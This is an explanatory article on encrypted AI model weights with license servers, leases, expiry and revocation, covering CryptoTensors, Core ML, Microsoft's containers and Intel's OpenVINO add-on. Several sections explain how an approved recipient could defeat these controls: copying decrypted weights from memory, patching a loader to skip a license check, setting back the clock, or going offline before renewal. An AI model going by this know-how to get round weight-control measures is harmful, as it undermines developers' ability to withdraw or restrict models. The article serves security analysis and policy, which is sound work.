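# Encrypted model weights with online license checks, reauthorization and expiry

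## What encrypted, licensed model weights are

Encrypted, licensed model weights are AI models that a developer distributes as scrambled files while keeping control of the key that unscrambles them. The recipient stores the whole model and runs it on their own hardware, but a program on their machine (the loader) must first get the key from a license server run by the developer or its agent. Some designs also require the loader to contact the server again periodically, and they stop the model when a set date passes or the server refuses a request.

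Encrypted, licensed weights are a compromise between the two usual ways of supplying a model. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and answer requests over the internet, which requires customers to send it their data. If it instead publishes the model for anyone to download, it loses control of it. The law firm Cooley notes in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) that businesses with trade secrets or regulated data have good reason to want a model on their own premises. By locking the weights, the developer hopes to give these customers a local copy that it can still disable.

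### Why a plain download is final

A trained model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's output is useful. Running the finished model is called inference. An inference program turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. Inference programs are generic, and many are free. The weights contain almost all of what distinguishes one model from another and what the developer paid for. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in shared data centers, describes them as a compact, executable form of the developer's investment. A competitor who obtains a copy can offer the model to customers, or fine-tune it (train it further on new data), at negligible extra cost.

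An open-weight release puts that list of numbers on a public website. Every download is a complete, working copy that no longer depends on the developer.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the consequence with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. The change reached every user because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the website Hugging Face. Taking down the page would make such a model harder to find but would not affect the copies people had already downloaded.

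The UK government's AI Security Institute makes the same point about dangerous abilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, 2026) counts controlling user access and withdrawing a model among the options that a developer permanently loses on release. It also lists permanence as a benefit to users, who get a dependable base that no provider can change or discontinue. A lock with an expiry date removes that benefit, so even a recipient with no bad intentions may want to get round it.

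Most open-weight models come with a legal license. Cooley describes bespoke contract terms on commercial use, redistribution and attribution. Such terms deter people who fear a lawsuit, but the model runs just as well for those who ignore them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a policy paper from a Brussels think tank, cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's license terms expressly prohibited. The license that a license server issues, by contrast, is a piece of data that the software needs in order to run.

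### The lock and its three promises

Because the weights are encrypted, the developer can let a file of hundreds of gigabytes circulate and guard only a short key.

Ordinary symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts, is enough for this. The encryption function *E* combines the weights *W* with a key *K*, typically a random string of 256 bits (32 bytes), to produce a scrambled file *C* = *E*(*K*, *W*). The decryption function *D* recovers the weights exactly, as *W* = *D*(*K*, *C*). Without *K*, *C* looks like random noise, and guessing the key would mean working through about 10^77 possibilities. A developer can therefore leave *C* on a public website, for instance in CryptoTensors, a file format for encrypted weights.

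The second equation is decryption, which returns the original weights, called the plaintext weights. They have no expiry date or connection to a server, and any standard inference program can use them. Every restriction on their use therefore has to come from the surrounding software.

A developer who adopts such a scheme wants to promise three things, which depend on different parts of the machinery.

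1. Only approved recipients can run the model. The license server keeps a list and releases the key to those on it. For the promise to hold, nobody on the list may pass on the key or the plaintext weights.
2. Access ends on a date. The loader compares the date in the license with a clock and stops once the date has passed. Here the developer relies on a clock that the recipient cannot set back, and on a loader that the recipient cannot alter.
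3. Access can end early. The developer has no way to reach into the recipient's computer and delete a file; all it can do is refuse the next request. So the loader has to work on a lease, a permit that runs out after a fixed time unless the server renews it. The server's refusal to renew is what revocation amounts to in practice, and the model may go on running until the current lease is up.

It is easy to keep one of these promises without the others. For example, someone who emails a colleague an encrypted archive and gives them the password by phone has restricted the file to an approved recipient, but the file won't expire and the sender can't take it back.

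### Memory and administrator rights

Encryption protects a file on a disk, but the file cannot be used while it is encrypted. To compute with data, a computer first copies it into RAM, its fast working memory. Large models do most of their arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU), which has its own memory, and the weights stay there for as long as the model runs. They must be in plaintext, because an ordinary GPU would produce meaningless results if it multiplied a user's input by encrypted weights.

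Encryption protects model weights at some stages but not others. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research organization, recommends encrypting weights "at rest and in transit", that is, on the disk and on the network. In May 2024, OpenAI proposed hardware that would also keep weights encrypted until they were loaded on the GPU, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. This would reduce the time that unencrypted weights are exposed, but they would still be exposed while the model is running.

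An operating system normally keeps programs apart, so a web browser cannot read the memory of a banking application. An administrator can bypass this separation and inspect the memory of any running program, replace any file, change the clock, and cut or redirect the network connection. The owner of a computer can usually get administrator rights, and on a standard machine the loader cannot hide anything from someone who has them, including the plaintext weights in memory.

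### The outsider and the approved recipient

How good the lock is depends almost entirely on who is trying to open it.

Encryption alone protects the weights well against an outsider who has only the encrypted file, perhaps from a public download or a stolen disk. To decrypt it, the outsider has to steal a key, trick the license server into releasing one, or find an insider who will help.

An approved recipient has the file, a valid key and full control of the machine. They don't need to break the encryption, because the system decrypts the weights every time they start the model. They only need to save a copy of the decrypted weights. That copy runs without the loader, never contacts the server, and works for anyone they give it to, so all three promises fail. A recipient who cannot copy the weights may still try to keep the loader running past its expiry date.

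Only this second person matters for recall, because revocation means withdrawing access from somebody who had it, and an outsider never did. A developer will want to revoke access just when the recipient is least likely to cooperate, such as after a contract dispute or on evidence of misuse.

If one recipient is skilled enough to break a license lock and willing to leak the unlocked weights, that may also be enough to give everyone else access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes the same problem with a model's safeguards, which ordinary users need not remove themselves because a professional team can do so and republish the result.

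Technical writing on model protection does not always distinguish between the two adversaries. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) presents a method that alters a model so that it performs well only with an access key. The paper says that every revision "stays locked to outsiders", while the authorized holder always recovers full accuracy. This addresses the easy case, keeping out people without the key. The paper leaves revocation after a compromise of the access channel to future work.

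NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs used for AI, is more explicit in its *Trust & Threat Model*. The document describes a system in which a model provider ships encrypted weights to another company's machines, and it specifies what each party may see. The machines' operator must not see unencrypted weights, keys or decrypted memory. The customer whose data goes into the model may not see the weights either. To enforce this, NVIDIA relies on a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The first threat on the document's list is a host administrator reading memory. The document excludes physical attacks and side channels (leaks through, for example, timing or power use), which is a considerable limitation when the recipient has the machine in their own building.

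### Where the idea came from

Encrypted, licensed model weights combine older techniques. Film studios sold DVDs with encrypted video and licensed the keys to makers of players. Game publishers made their products contact a server before starting. Vendors of expensive engineering software had customers install license servers, from which each workstation borrowed a permit for a limited time, and much of the vocabulary of license servers and expiry comes from that software. All of these sellers also had to protect their products from approved recipients, the paying customers who possessed them.

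Companies that put AI models on phones and other devices adopted the practice for commercial reasons. *Efficient Low-Latency Dynamic Licensing for Deep Neural Network Deployment on Edge Devices* (2021) says that the models are the product and so need customer licensing. Its method varies a model's accuracy by license tier. In one example, free customers receive a small network in which the first layers' weights with magnitudes between 0.5 and 0.8 are set to zero, which lowers accuracy from 98% to 70%. Paying customers receive the missing weights. Withholding weights is secure against any free user, because free users never hold them. The scheme offers no way to take the weights back from someone who has paid.

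In AI policy, the idea appears in *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which argues that developers should let people use a model without giving them the information needed to copy or change it. The chapter mostly recommends cloud services, but it also considers models that run on the user's own hardware. It lists encrypting the weights as one way to limit how users modify and copy these models, and cites methods that train a model to perform well only when the user supplies a secret key. It also discusses software license keys, which could restrict who runs a model and, if time-limited, let the developer revoke access.

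Shevlane thought license keys would probably be less secure than the cloud equivalent and would not let the developer watch how people used the model, and described local control in general as "an uphill struggle". Still, some systems need a local copy, and Shevlane's example is a self-driving car that cannot count on an internet connection. But a car that is offline too often for a cloud service may also be offline too often for frequent license check-ins.

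Of the various later proposals, *OML* (2024) comes closest to the scheme described here. Anyone may download a model, but it gives good output only with a valid cryptographic permission. *OML* concedes that this is especially hard to enforce when users can see the weights.

Other proposals attach the license to the chip instead of the file. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), on security hardware for AI processors, lists possible uses that include requiring a non-expired license for large computations and requiring weights to be encrypted when they leave the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses renewable chip licenses that allow a metered amount of computation, and treats how well they resist tampering as an open question. One reason to license chips comes from *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues that export controls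 have worked reasonably well on traceable physical goods, but that weights are more like encryption software than centrifuges because anyone can distribute the files instantly.

Policy papers from 2025 and 2026 that deal with the weights themselves discuss locks only briefly. Özcan and colleagues mention Deep-Lock, one of the methods in Shevlane's list, which they say might let only authorized users modify a model, and they call this line of work early-stage. For riskier models, they put more emphasis on vetting, with downloads reserved for credentialed researchers. Tse and colleagues find parameter-level encryption and GPU-side key management "conceptually promising" but not yet demonstrated on frontier models. They cite OpenAI's 2024 proposal for the idea, but that proposal aimed to stop thieves from taking weights out of a developer's infrastructure and has little bearing on a customer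 who already has them.

Casper and colleagues sort technical safeguards for open-weight models into five categories, from curating training data to tracing released models. None includes license locks, partly because they consider only machine-learning methods that a user cannot trivially disable. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) dismisses access controls, monitoring and protected hardware on the grounds that users who can run a model independently bypass all three. This is true of weights already public in plaintext, but whether it is true of a file that decrypts only inside protected hardware depends on how well the hardware protects the decryption key.

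Thinking Machines, a developer that publishes open-weight models, chose another route. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes widening access in stages, and lists the ability to revoke access as an advantage of the stages in which the company still hosts the weights. The paper treats releasing the weights as irreversible.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill by US representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require top AI companies to build the means to shut down, throttle or suspend their powerful systems, according to POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A company can do this for models on its own servers, but for a copy on a customer's machine it would need a lock that the customer cannot remove.

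## Encrypting the weights and releasing the key

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole path from a developer's plaintext weights to a model running on someone else's machine. The researchers, who work at Huawei and two Chinese universities, built and measured a prototype.

CryptoTensors extends Safetensors, one of the most popular file formats for open-weight models. A Safetensors file has a header and a body. The body holds the weights, divided into tensors, which are blocks of numbers (usually matrices) that each belong to one part of the model. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B has 32 billion weights in 707 tensors. The header is readable text that lists each tensor's name, shape, number type and position in the file.

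An inference program can use the tensor positions in the header to fetch one tensor without reading the rest. If the whole file were encrypted, the program would have to decrypt all of it before it could find anything. CryptoTensors therefore encrypts each tensor separately and leaves the header readable, so anyone with the file can read the tensors' names and shapes, which reveal much of the model's architecture. A line in the current library's documentation describes the header as encrypted, but the format specification on the same page contradicts it.

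### Data keys and the master key

Call the tensors *W*₁ to *W*ₙ. For each tensor *W*ᵢ, the developer's software draws a random data key *K*ᵢ and encrypts the tensor with AES-GCM, a standard symmetric cipher, here with 256-bit keys:

(*C*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ) = *E*(*K*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ, *W*ᵢ)

The encrypted tensor *C*ᵢ is exactly as long as the original, so the positions in the header stay correct. The initialization vector *v*ᵢ is a number that the software never uses twice with the same key, so identical tensors do not produce identical ciphertext. The authentication tag *t*ᵢ is a short check value that only someone with *K*ᵢ can compute. If anyone changes a single bit of *C*ᵢ, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails.

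The developer now has 707 secret keys to deliver. To avoid this, the software encrypts ("wraps") the data keys too, all with one master key *M*:

(*B*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ) = *E*(*M*, *u*ᵢ, *K*ᵢ)

*B*ᵢ is the wrapped data key, and *u*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are its own initialization vector and tag. Nobody can unwrap *B*ᵢ without *M*, so the wrapped keys can go in the public header. *M*, which is 32 bytes long, is the only secret left to deliver.

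Wrapping also makes the master key easy to change. The developer re-encrypts 707 short data keys and leaves about 65 gigabytes of tensors unchanged. The current CryptoTensors library includes functions for rewrapping a file. Rewrapping doesn't revoke access, though, because it changes the *B*ᵢ but not the data keys themselves, so a recipient who saved the data keys can still open the new file.

The scheme is also weaker against leaks than one might expect from the number of keys. Zhu and colleagues describe a developer who puts the encrypted file on a public website and sends the master key to authorized users. Every authorized user then has the same 32-byte key, *M*, and any of them can let others open the file by sharing that key. The developer could wrap the data keys separately for each customer, but all customers would still share those keys.

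### The policy and the signature

The header also contains an access policy *P*, written in Rego, a language for access rules. The policy has a local part, which the loader evaluates on the recipient's machine, and a remote part, which the license server evaluates before it releases *M*. (Zhu and colleagues call the server a key broker service.) Another field gives the keys' location, which can be a local file, a web address or a key server.

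Finally, the developer signs the header. If *H* is the header and *S* the developer's private signing key, the signature is

σ = Sign(*S*, *H*)

Anyone with the matching public key can check that the header *H* has not changed since the developer signed it, but only someone with the private key *S* can produce a valid signature σ. The server needs this signature because it reads the policy from the header that the recipient sends. Without the signature, a recipient could edit the policy so that every machine qualifies. An old copy of the file still carries its old policy with a valid signature, so a developer who later tightens the rules must also make the server reject the old header.

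### Loading, step by step

1. The loader reads the header and looks for the field with the key information. If the field is missing, it treats the file as ordinary Safetensors.
2. It fetches the public signing key from the place that the header names and checks σ against *H*.
3. It evaluates the local part of *P*. For this it may collect measurements of the machine, such as a device identifier or an attestation report, which is a statement signed by the hardware about the software running on it.
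4. If the master key is on a server, the loader opens a secure connection and sends *H* together with the measurements.
5. The server checks the signature for itself and evaluates the remote part of *P* against the measurements. If the machine passes, the server returns *M*.
6. When the inference program first asks for tensor *i*, the loader unwraps the data key, *K*ᵢ = *D*(*M*, *u*ᵢ, *B*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ), and uses it to decrypt the tensor, *W*ᵢ = *D*(*K*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ). Decryption includes checking the tag. The loader keeps the plaintext tensor in memory and supplies the same copy on later requests.

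The signature check in step 2 and the local policy in step 3 run on the recipient's machine. They catch damaged files and honest mistakes, but a recipient who can edit the loader can remove both. The signature check is also weak because the header being verified tells the loader where to find the public key, so someone who forges a header can name their own key. The check therefore proves little unless the loader can verify the key separately, for example through a certificate from an authority it already trusts.

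The server's decision in step 5 is different because the recipient cannot overrule it. However, the decision is only as reliable as the measurements, which come from the recipient's machine and may be forged.

Decrypting on first use saves work when a program needs only part of a model. It makes little difference for a model like Qwen3-32B, which uses all its layers for every word, so the whole model is soon in memory in plaintext. By then the loader also has *M*, and no later step requires it to contact the server again, so a developer who wants leases has to add them.

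### The cost of encryption

Zhu and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights, in two widely used inference programs, Transformers and vLLM. These are the results for the largest model:

| Qwen3-32B | Unencrypted file | Encrypted file |
|---|---|---|
| Loading time, Transformers | 21.2 s | 107.7 s |
| Generation speed, Transformers | 10.29 tokens/s | 10.36 tokens/s |
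| Loading time, vLLM | 7.6 s | 111.9 s |
| Generation speed, vLLM | 43.09 tokens/s | 42.93 tokens/s |

Encrypted weights took five times as long to load as unencrypted ones in Transformers and almost fifteen times as long in vLLM, but generation speed did not change beyond measurement noise. This is expected because the loader decrypts each tensor only once. By the time the model produces its first token (a word or part of a word), the accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) holds the same plaintext numbers it would have loaded from an ordinary file and does the same arithmetic with them. The model also used the same amount of accelerator memory in both cases.

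Decryption accounts for little of the extra loading time. In a profiling test, one tensor of about 300 megabytes took 0.41 seconds to load. The prototype spent 0.19 seconds copying the encrypted data into a buffer, 0.055 seconds decrypting it, and 0.17 seconds converting the result into a Python object. Decryption therefore took 13.5% of the total. At that speed, decrypting all of Qwen3-32B would take about 12 seconds, while the encrypted file added 86 seconds to loading in Transformers.

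Most of the delay therefore comes from unnecessary copying in the prototype, as its developers acknowledge. They changed the Safetensors code as little as possible and expect to remove redundant copies. Version 0.2 of the library already passes decrypted data to recent versions of Python without making the final copy.

The ratios in the table may also overstate the delay a user would notice. The test server kept its files on a hard disk, which reads perhaps a quarter of a gigabyte per second. Loading 65 gigabytes in 7.6 seconds requires more than thirty times that speed, so the operating system had probably kept the file in the server's 512 gigabytes of RAM from an earlier run (each benchmark ran 20 times). After a fresh start, reading the file from disk would take several minutes with or without encryption.

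Copying also increases memory use. In a test that loaded every tensor of Qwen3-32B through PyTorch, the software library on which Transformers runs, peak RAM use tripled from about 62 to 186 gigabytes. The prototype holds up to three copies of a tensor during the transfer: the encrypted data and two plaintext copies, which are the decrypted data and the Python object. The increase was much smaller in Transformers itself, from about 6 to 10 gigabytes. The file hardly grows, because each encrypted tensor adds only about a quarter of a kilobyte to the header, or 178 kilobytes for the whole of Qwen3-32B.

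The format also lets a developer encrypt only some tensors. In a test with the 8-billion-weight model, encrypting 10% of the tensors made saving the file only about 5% slower. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers could encrypt just the proprietary or fine-tuned parts and still get strong confidentiality. Their experiment does not support this, because they chose the tensors at random and measured time and memory, not what an attacker could do with the unencrypted 90%. If a company has fine-tuned a public model, an attacker can fill the gaps with tensors from the public version and may get something close to the company's product. Full encryption adds a minute or two at startup and no delay afterwards, so there seems little reason to take that risk.

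### A threat model without approved recipients

The threat model in *CryptoTensors* assumes an adversary who has full access to the model file and can copy it, inspect it and try to reverse engineer it with any tool, but who does not have the keys that decrypt the tensors. The paper also assumes a trustworthy, "state-of-the-art" key server, and treats the protection of that server and of the key distribution system as out of scope.

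The scheme is convincing against this adversary, an outsider, because there is no known practical way to decrypt AES-GCM data without the key if the software uses AES-GCM correctly. The threat model stops covering approved recipients as soon as *M* reaches their machines.

The paper's measurements likewise cover encryption and decryption, not key release. The paper leaves a detailed demonstration of the format with a remote key server to future work. The format also doesn't require a server. The current library accepts keys from a file on disk or an environment variable (a setting that the operating system passes to a program), and a developer who uses either gives the recipient the master key.

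At least one business, KoalaVault, supplies the missing part. Its *Koava* tool converts a Safetensors model to the encrypted format, registers it with the KoalaVault platform and uploads it to Hugging Face. For users who run such a model in vLLM, KoalaVault offers a key provider, the component that obtains the key for the loader. It publishes the key provider only as compiled code, which is harder to read and change than source code but still runs on the user's machine.

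*C8s* (2026), a design for running software in trusted execution environments on rented machines, specifies key release more carefully and uses encrypted model weights as its standard example. The protected program on the rented machine creates a public and private key pair. The hardware includes the public key in its attestation report, which ties the key to that program. A broker checks the report and forwards the request to a service run by the owner of the weights. That service also checks the report, using the chip maker's root of trust (the key the chip maker uses to certify its chips). If the report passes, the service encrypts the weights' decryption key with the program's public key and sends it back.

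Someone who intercepts the reply cannot use it, because the private key that opens it never leaves the protected program. The owner can also refuse any individual request. All of this assumes the hardware keeps the machine's operator out of the program's memory.

### Apple: a key that stays on the device

Apple has offered model encryption to app developers since 2020 through Core ML, its framework for running models on iPhones and other Apple devices. *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (2020), an Apple talk for developers, demonstrates the process. Xcode, Apple's programming tool, requests a key from Apple's servers. The servers generate the key, keep it and send a copy to the developer. Xcode then encrypts the model, which users receive inside the app or as a separate download.

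The first time the app loads the model, the operating system fetches the key from Apple and stores it on the device. It never needs to fetch that key again, according to Durant, so the model works offline from then on. The decrypted model exists only in memory, as with CryptoTensors.

Pastuszak (2026), in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, examined this system from the outside. Core ML encrypts models with AES-128, the same family of cipher with a shorter key that is still far too long to guess. FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, downloads the key and decrypts the model. The request to Apple contains the key's identifier, the model's name and the development team's identifier. Apple has obscured the code that builds the request and stores the key so heavily that Pastuszak could not extract the key. Attaching a debugger to the running app was still enough to get predictions from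 the model.

Core ML's key release is good at stopping a competitor from unpacking an app and taking the model file. However, the device keeps the key and does not request it again, so Apple cannot later withdraw access by refusing a request. The identifiers that Pastuszak found in the key request describe the model and its developer, not a particular customer, which fits a system meant to tie a model to an app.

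Even if an app needs only one request to a server, it has no usable model if that request fails. In *CoreML encrypted model key with limited network access*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer asks whether an app could fetch the key at installation, when the user is certainly online. The accepted answer is that Core ML fetches the key when the app loads the model, so developers should load the model the first time the user opens the app.

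In another thread, *ML models failed to decrypt and load*, two development teams report that encrypted models in their published apps suddenly stopped loading because Apple's server found no record of the key. The problem was gone by the next day. One team, which suspected an outage at Apple, reported that the error had hit all its users. This is hard to reconcile with Durant's account, since a device with a stored key should not have needed the server. Neither team could fix the problem itself. One considered generating a new key but noted that existing users would have to update the app first.

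Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App* still documents the feature, but Core ML is no longer Apple's main framework for neural networks. InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple was opening Core AI, the technology behind Apple Intelligence, to outside developers. Apple now directs developers to Core ML for other kinds of model, such as decision trees.

### Microsoft: a license file that is also a key

A computer with no internet connection cannot fetch a key at first launch. For customers with such computers, Microsoft offers disconnected containers, software packages that run speech recognition, translation, document reading and similar AI services entirely offline. Customers must apply, and Microsoft limits access to organizations it regards as strategic customers or partners with a need to work offline. An approved customer buys a commitment plan for the calendar year and downloads a license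 file.

The container uses the license file both to check the customer's rights and as a key to decrypt "certain files within each container image" (the image is the package Microsoft distributes). Microsoft does not specify which files, so they may be model weights, program code or both. If Microsoft changes the encrypted files in a new version, an old license file may fail to start it, and the customer then has to download a new license file.

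Microsoft can therefore deny new versions to a former customer by withholding the next license file. But the customer still has the old image and its matching license file, so withholding the next one doesn't stop the old version from working. Stopping it requires another mechanism, such as an expiry date that the software checks.

### Servers that only answer yes or no

A license server can validate a license without supplying a key, as it does with Intel's Security Add-on for OpenVINO, the company's toolkit for running models. According to OpenVINO's documentation, the developer gives the customer two files, the protected model and a license made out to that customer. The license can limit how long or how many times the customer may run the model, and the documentation's example is a 30-day license for a face-detection model. When the customer starts the model, the add-on checks with the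 license server that the license is valid and within its limits. If it is, the model loads. Since the server only validates the license, the customer's machine presumably already has what it needs to decrypt the model.

In both designs, the user sees a program contact a server and then start. In a yes-or-no system, the server returns *b*, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the loader contains an instruction of the form "if *b* = 1, compute *D*(*K*, *C*)". The decryption does not use *b*, and everything it does use is already on the machine, so a recipient can get the plaintext weights by changing the loader to skip the check. When the server supplies the key, its answer is an input to *D*, and no change to the loader can produce the missing 256 bits.

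Intel addressed this weakness by isolating the loader from the customer. The original add-on ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the system. Intel's *Secured AI Model Inferencing at the Edge* (2022) describes moving the add-on into a trusted execution environment on Intel processors, where decryption and inference take place. A yes-or-no check can work there as long as the recipient cannot read or alter what is inside. Intel no longer maintains the project, according to a notice in the code repository for Intel's *OpenVINO™ Security Add-on* (2020). OpenVINO's general security guide still calls the add-on the toolkit's main security measure. It also explains how developers can use their own encryption software, but they must then decrypt the model into ordinary memory before OpenVINO can load it.

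A license server that sends only a yes holds no keys, so it is a less valuable target for thieves. Otherwise, key release is the stronger design, but mainly before the server first releases the key. A recipient who has never had *M* cannot start the model by tampering with the loader. If the loader discards *M* when it shuts down and requests it again at the next start, the server can also refuse a recipient it approved before. But if the recipient has saved *M*, or if the system itself stores the key as Core ML does, a modified loader can ignore the server's later refusals.

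## Check-ins, expiry dates and revocation

If the loader contacts the license server only once, the developer has one chance to refuse. A lease gives the developer more chances, because the permit expires and the loader has to request another.

### A lease from request to shutdown

A sound lease needs roughly these steps, though products differ in the details. The server has a private signing key *S*, and the loader contains the matching public key.

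1. The loader sends the customer's account, identifiers for the model and the machine, and a random number *N* that it has just generated. Without *N*, a recipient could record one approval and feed it to the loader again after the server had started refusing.
2. The server looks up the account. If the customer may continue, the server sets an end time *T*, which is the current time plus the lease length *L*. It returns the answer *A* = (account, model, machine, *N*, *T*) with the signature σ = Sign(*S*, *A*). Because of the signature, the recipient cannot write their own approval or move *T* to a later date. Because *A* names the account and machine, they cannot lend the lease to someone else.
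3. The loader checks σ and compares the *N* in the answer with the one it sent. If both are right, it unlocks the model.
4. The loader saves the lease on disk, so that the model can restart without the server while the lease lasts.
5. After an interval *h*, well before *T*, the loader sends a new request with a new random number. If the server approves it, the customer gets a fresh lease of length *L*. Renewing early means that one failed connection does no harm.
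6. If renewal fails, the loader keeps trying. At *T*, the model either stops or enters a grace period, during which it still runs but warns the user. An honest customer can use this time to repair a connection or pay an overdue bill.
7. When the time is up, the loader stops accepting requests and erases the key and the plaintext weights from memory. If it only stopped accepting requests, the weights would still be there to copy.

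The server should sign its refusals as well as its approvals. Otherwise, anyone who can tamper with the network connection could shut down a paying customer's model by forging a refusal.

The random number protects only the exchange in which the loader sent it. A lease saved on disk remains valid until *T*, and the loader has to rely on the machine's clock, which a recipient may be able to set back.

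Saving the lease in step 4 also has a drawback, because the loader must save the decryption key on the machine with it so that the model can restart without the server. A developer can avoid this by making the loader fetch the key at every start. But then a customer whose machine loses power during a server outage cannot restart the model until the server is back, even if the lease is still valid.

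### How long should a lease last?

Suppose the loader renews its lease at time 0, the lease ends at time *L*, and the next renewal is due at time *h*. If the developer revokes access at time *r*, between 0 and *h*, the recipient can keep running the model for another *L* − *r*. The worst case for the developer is a revocation just after a renewal, which leaves the recipient almost the full *L*.

If the server breaks down at time *r* instead, an honest customer also has *L* − *r* left, so the model keeps running for between *L* − *h* and *L* after the breakdown.

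| Lease length *L* | Renewal interval *h* | A revoked recipient can run for | An honest customer survives an outage of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1 hour | up to 24 hours | 23 to 24 hours |
| 14 days | 1 day | up to 14 days | 13 to 14 days |

The last two columns are so close because in both cases the loader has a valid lease and no renewal. A loader that receives a signed refusal could stop immediately, which would shorten the delay to *h*. However, a recipient who expects a refusal can disconnect the machine before the next check-in, so the developer can only count on *L*.

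A 24-hour lease would probably have let customers keep using their models during the key-server fault that stopped two teams' encrypted Core ML models from loading, because the fault ended by the next day. It would not cover a network failure lasting a long weekend. A 14-day lease would, but two weeks is a long time to let someone misuse a model.

The renewal interval is easier to choose. With a 24-hour lease renewed every 12 hours, a customer may have only 12 hours left when an outage begins. Renewing hourly raises that minimum to 23 hours without giving a revoked recipient any extra time. It sends more traffic to the server, but the messages are tiny.

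For security purposes, a grace period is part of the lease. If the loader allows three days of grace after a 24-hour lease, a revoked recipient can run the model for up to four days.

If the developer goes out of business, customers can no longer renew their licenses, so every honest customer's model stops within *L*. A customer who secretly saved the plaintext weights is unaffected. The developer could promise to release the master key if it closes, and deposit a copy with a third party in case it can't keep that promise, but the key could then be stolen from the third party as well.

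### OpenVINO: a check at loading

According to OpenVINO's documentation, the software vendor that supplies the model, rather than Intel, hosts the license server for Intel's Security Add-on. The vendor ties each license to a certificate that the customer provides, and the license also contains the license server's certificate. The add-on checks the server's certificate during use, which should prevent a customer from setting up a fake server that approves everything.

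The add-on contacts the server when the customer loads the model, so loading requires an internet connection. The documentation does not describe any later check. If there is none, a customer with a 30-day license could load the model on day 29 and leave it running past day 30. A limit on the number of runs would also not limit how long each run lasts, and revocation would take effect only at the next restart.

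How an outage affects an honest customer then depends on luck. A model that is already running can continue indefinitely, but one that has just crashed cannot restart until the server is back.

Intel no longer maintains the add-on, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists its code repository as archived. The last change was on October 28, 2024, four years after the repository was created. Existing installations can keep running because the vendors run the license servers themselves, but customers can no longer expect security fixes from Intel. Customers of such a scheme therefore depend on the maker of the protection software as well as the maker of the model.

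### Microsoft: ten tries or an expiry date

Microsoft offers its AI containers in connected and disconnected versions, which use the same software image but have very different rules for checking in.

A connected container runs on the customer's machine and reports usage to a billing server. Microsoft's *Install and run containers*, a guide to its document-reading service for Azure customers in China, gives the timing. The container reports about every 10 to 15 minutes. If it cannot connect, it tries 10 times at the same interval, then stops serving requests until it can reach the billing server again. (The guide also mentions an "allowed time window" without stating its length. Presumably the ten tries are that window.)

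This amounts to a lease of ten reporting intervals, or 100 to 150 minutes. By the same calculation, a container that reports every 10 minutes can keep running for 90 to 100 minutes of an outage, and one that reports every 15 minutes can keep running for 135 to 150 minutes.

Such a short lease makes sense for billing, because Microsoft charges for these containers by use and loses money on any use that a container does not report. According to Microsoft's FAQ, the reports contain the type of container and the amount of use, but no customer data. When answering the FAQ's question about how long a container can operate offline, Microsoft gives no number and repeats that containers "are not licensed to run without being connected to Azure for metering".

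The customer carries the risk of an outage. Microsoft offers no service-level agreement (a commitment to a minimum standard of service) for containers because, it says, they are on-premises software that customers configure themselves. That is reasonable for the customer's own hardware, but a connected container also needs Microsoft's billing server. Customers may not be able to tell an outage from a refusal. Microsoft's FAQ lists separate error messages for a failed connection and an exhausted quota, but the installation guide says an "out of quota" error indicates that the container is not communicating with the billing server.

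Disconnected containers do not check in. Microsoft's *Containers in disconnected (offline) environments* explains that the customer starts the container once while online to download a license file. The file contains an expiration date, after which the customer can no longer use it to run the container. Until then, the container writes its usage records to the customer's disk.

In the support question *How to extend validity of disconnected container license?* (Ghosh, 2024), a customer testing an offline speech-recognition container had received a warning that the license would expire in three days. A Microsoft employee replied that trial licenses last three months, after which the customer needs an annual license. A customer who wants a longer trial can switch to a connected container.

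A one-year license is a lease with no renewals during its term, so *h* equals *L*. The honest customer's margin then ranges from zero to a year, depending on when they downloaded the file. Revocation can also take up to a year, thousands of times longer than with a connected container.

Microsoft has less reason to worry about this than you might think from the numbers. It charges the full price of an annual plan at purchase, so it has no monthly bill to enforce. It also vets the buyers, which it mostly does not do for connected customers. It seems sensible for a vendor to choose its customers more carefully when it cannot check on them often.

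### What revocation reaches

When a server refuses a recipient, it withholds things the recipient does not have yet, such as the next lease, the key for the next start, or the key to a later version of the model. The refusal does not change anything already on the recipient's machine.

To go further, the developer would need control of the machine itself. For example, the security writer Bruce Schneier explains in *File Deletion* that Amazon was able to delete a book customers had already bought because it controls all Kindle e-readers.

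Revocation may be delayed even when the loader works as intended. Once the prototype by Zhu and colleagues has loaded a model, a refusal by the key server has no effect until the program next starts. To stop it sooner, a developer has to add a timer that shuts the program down.

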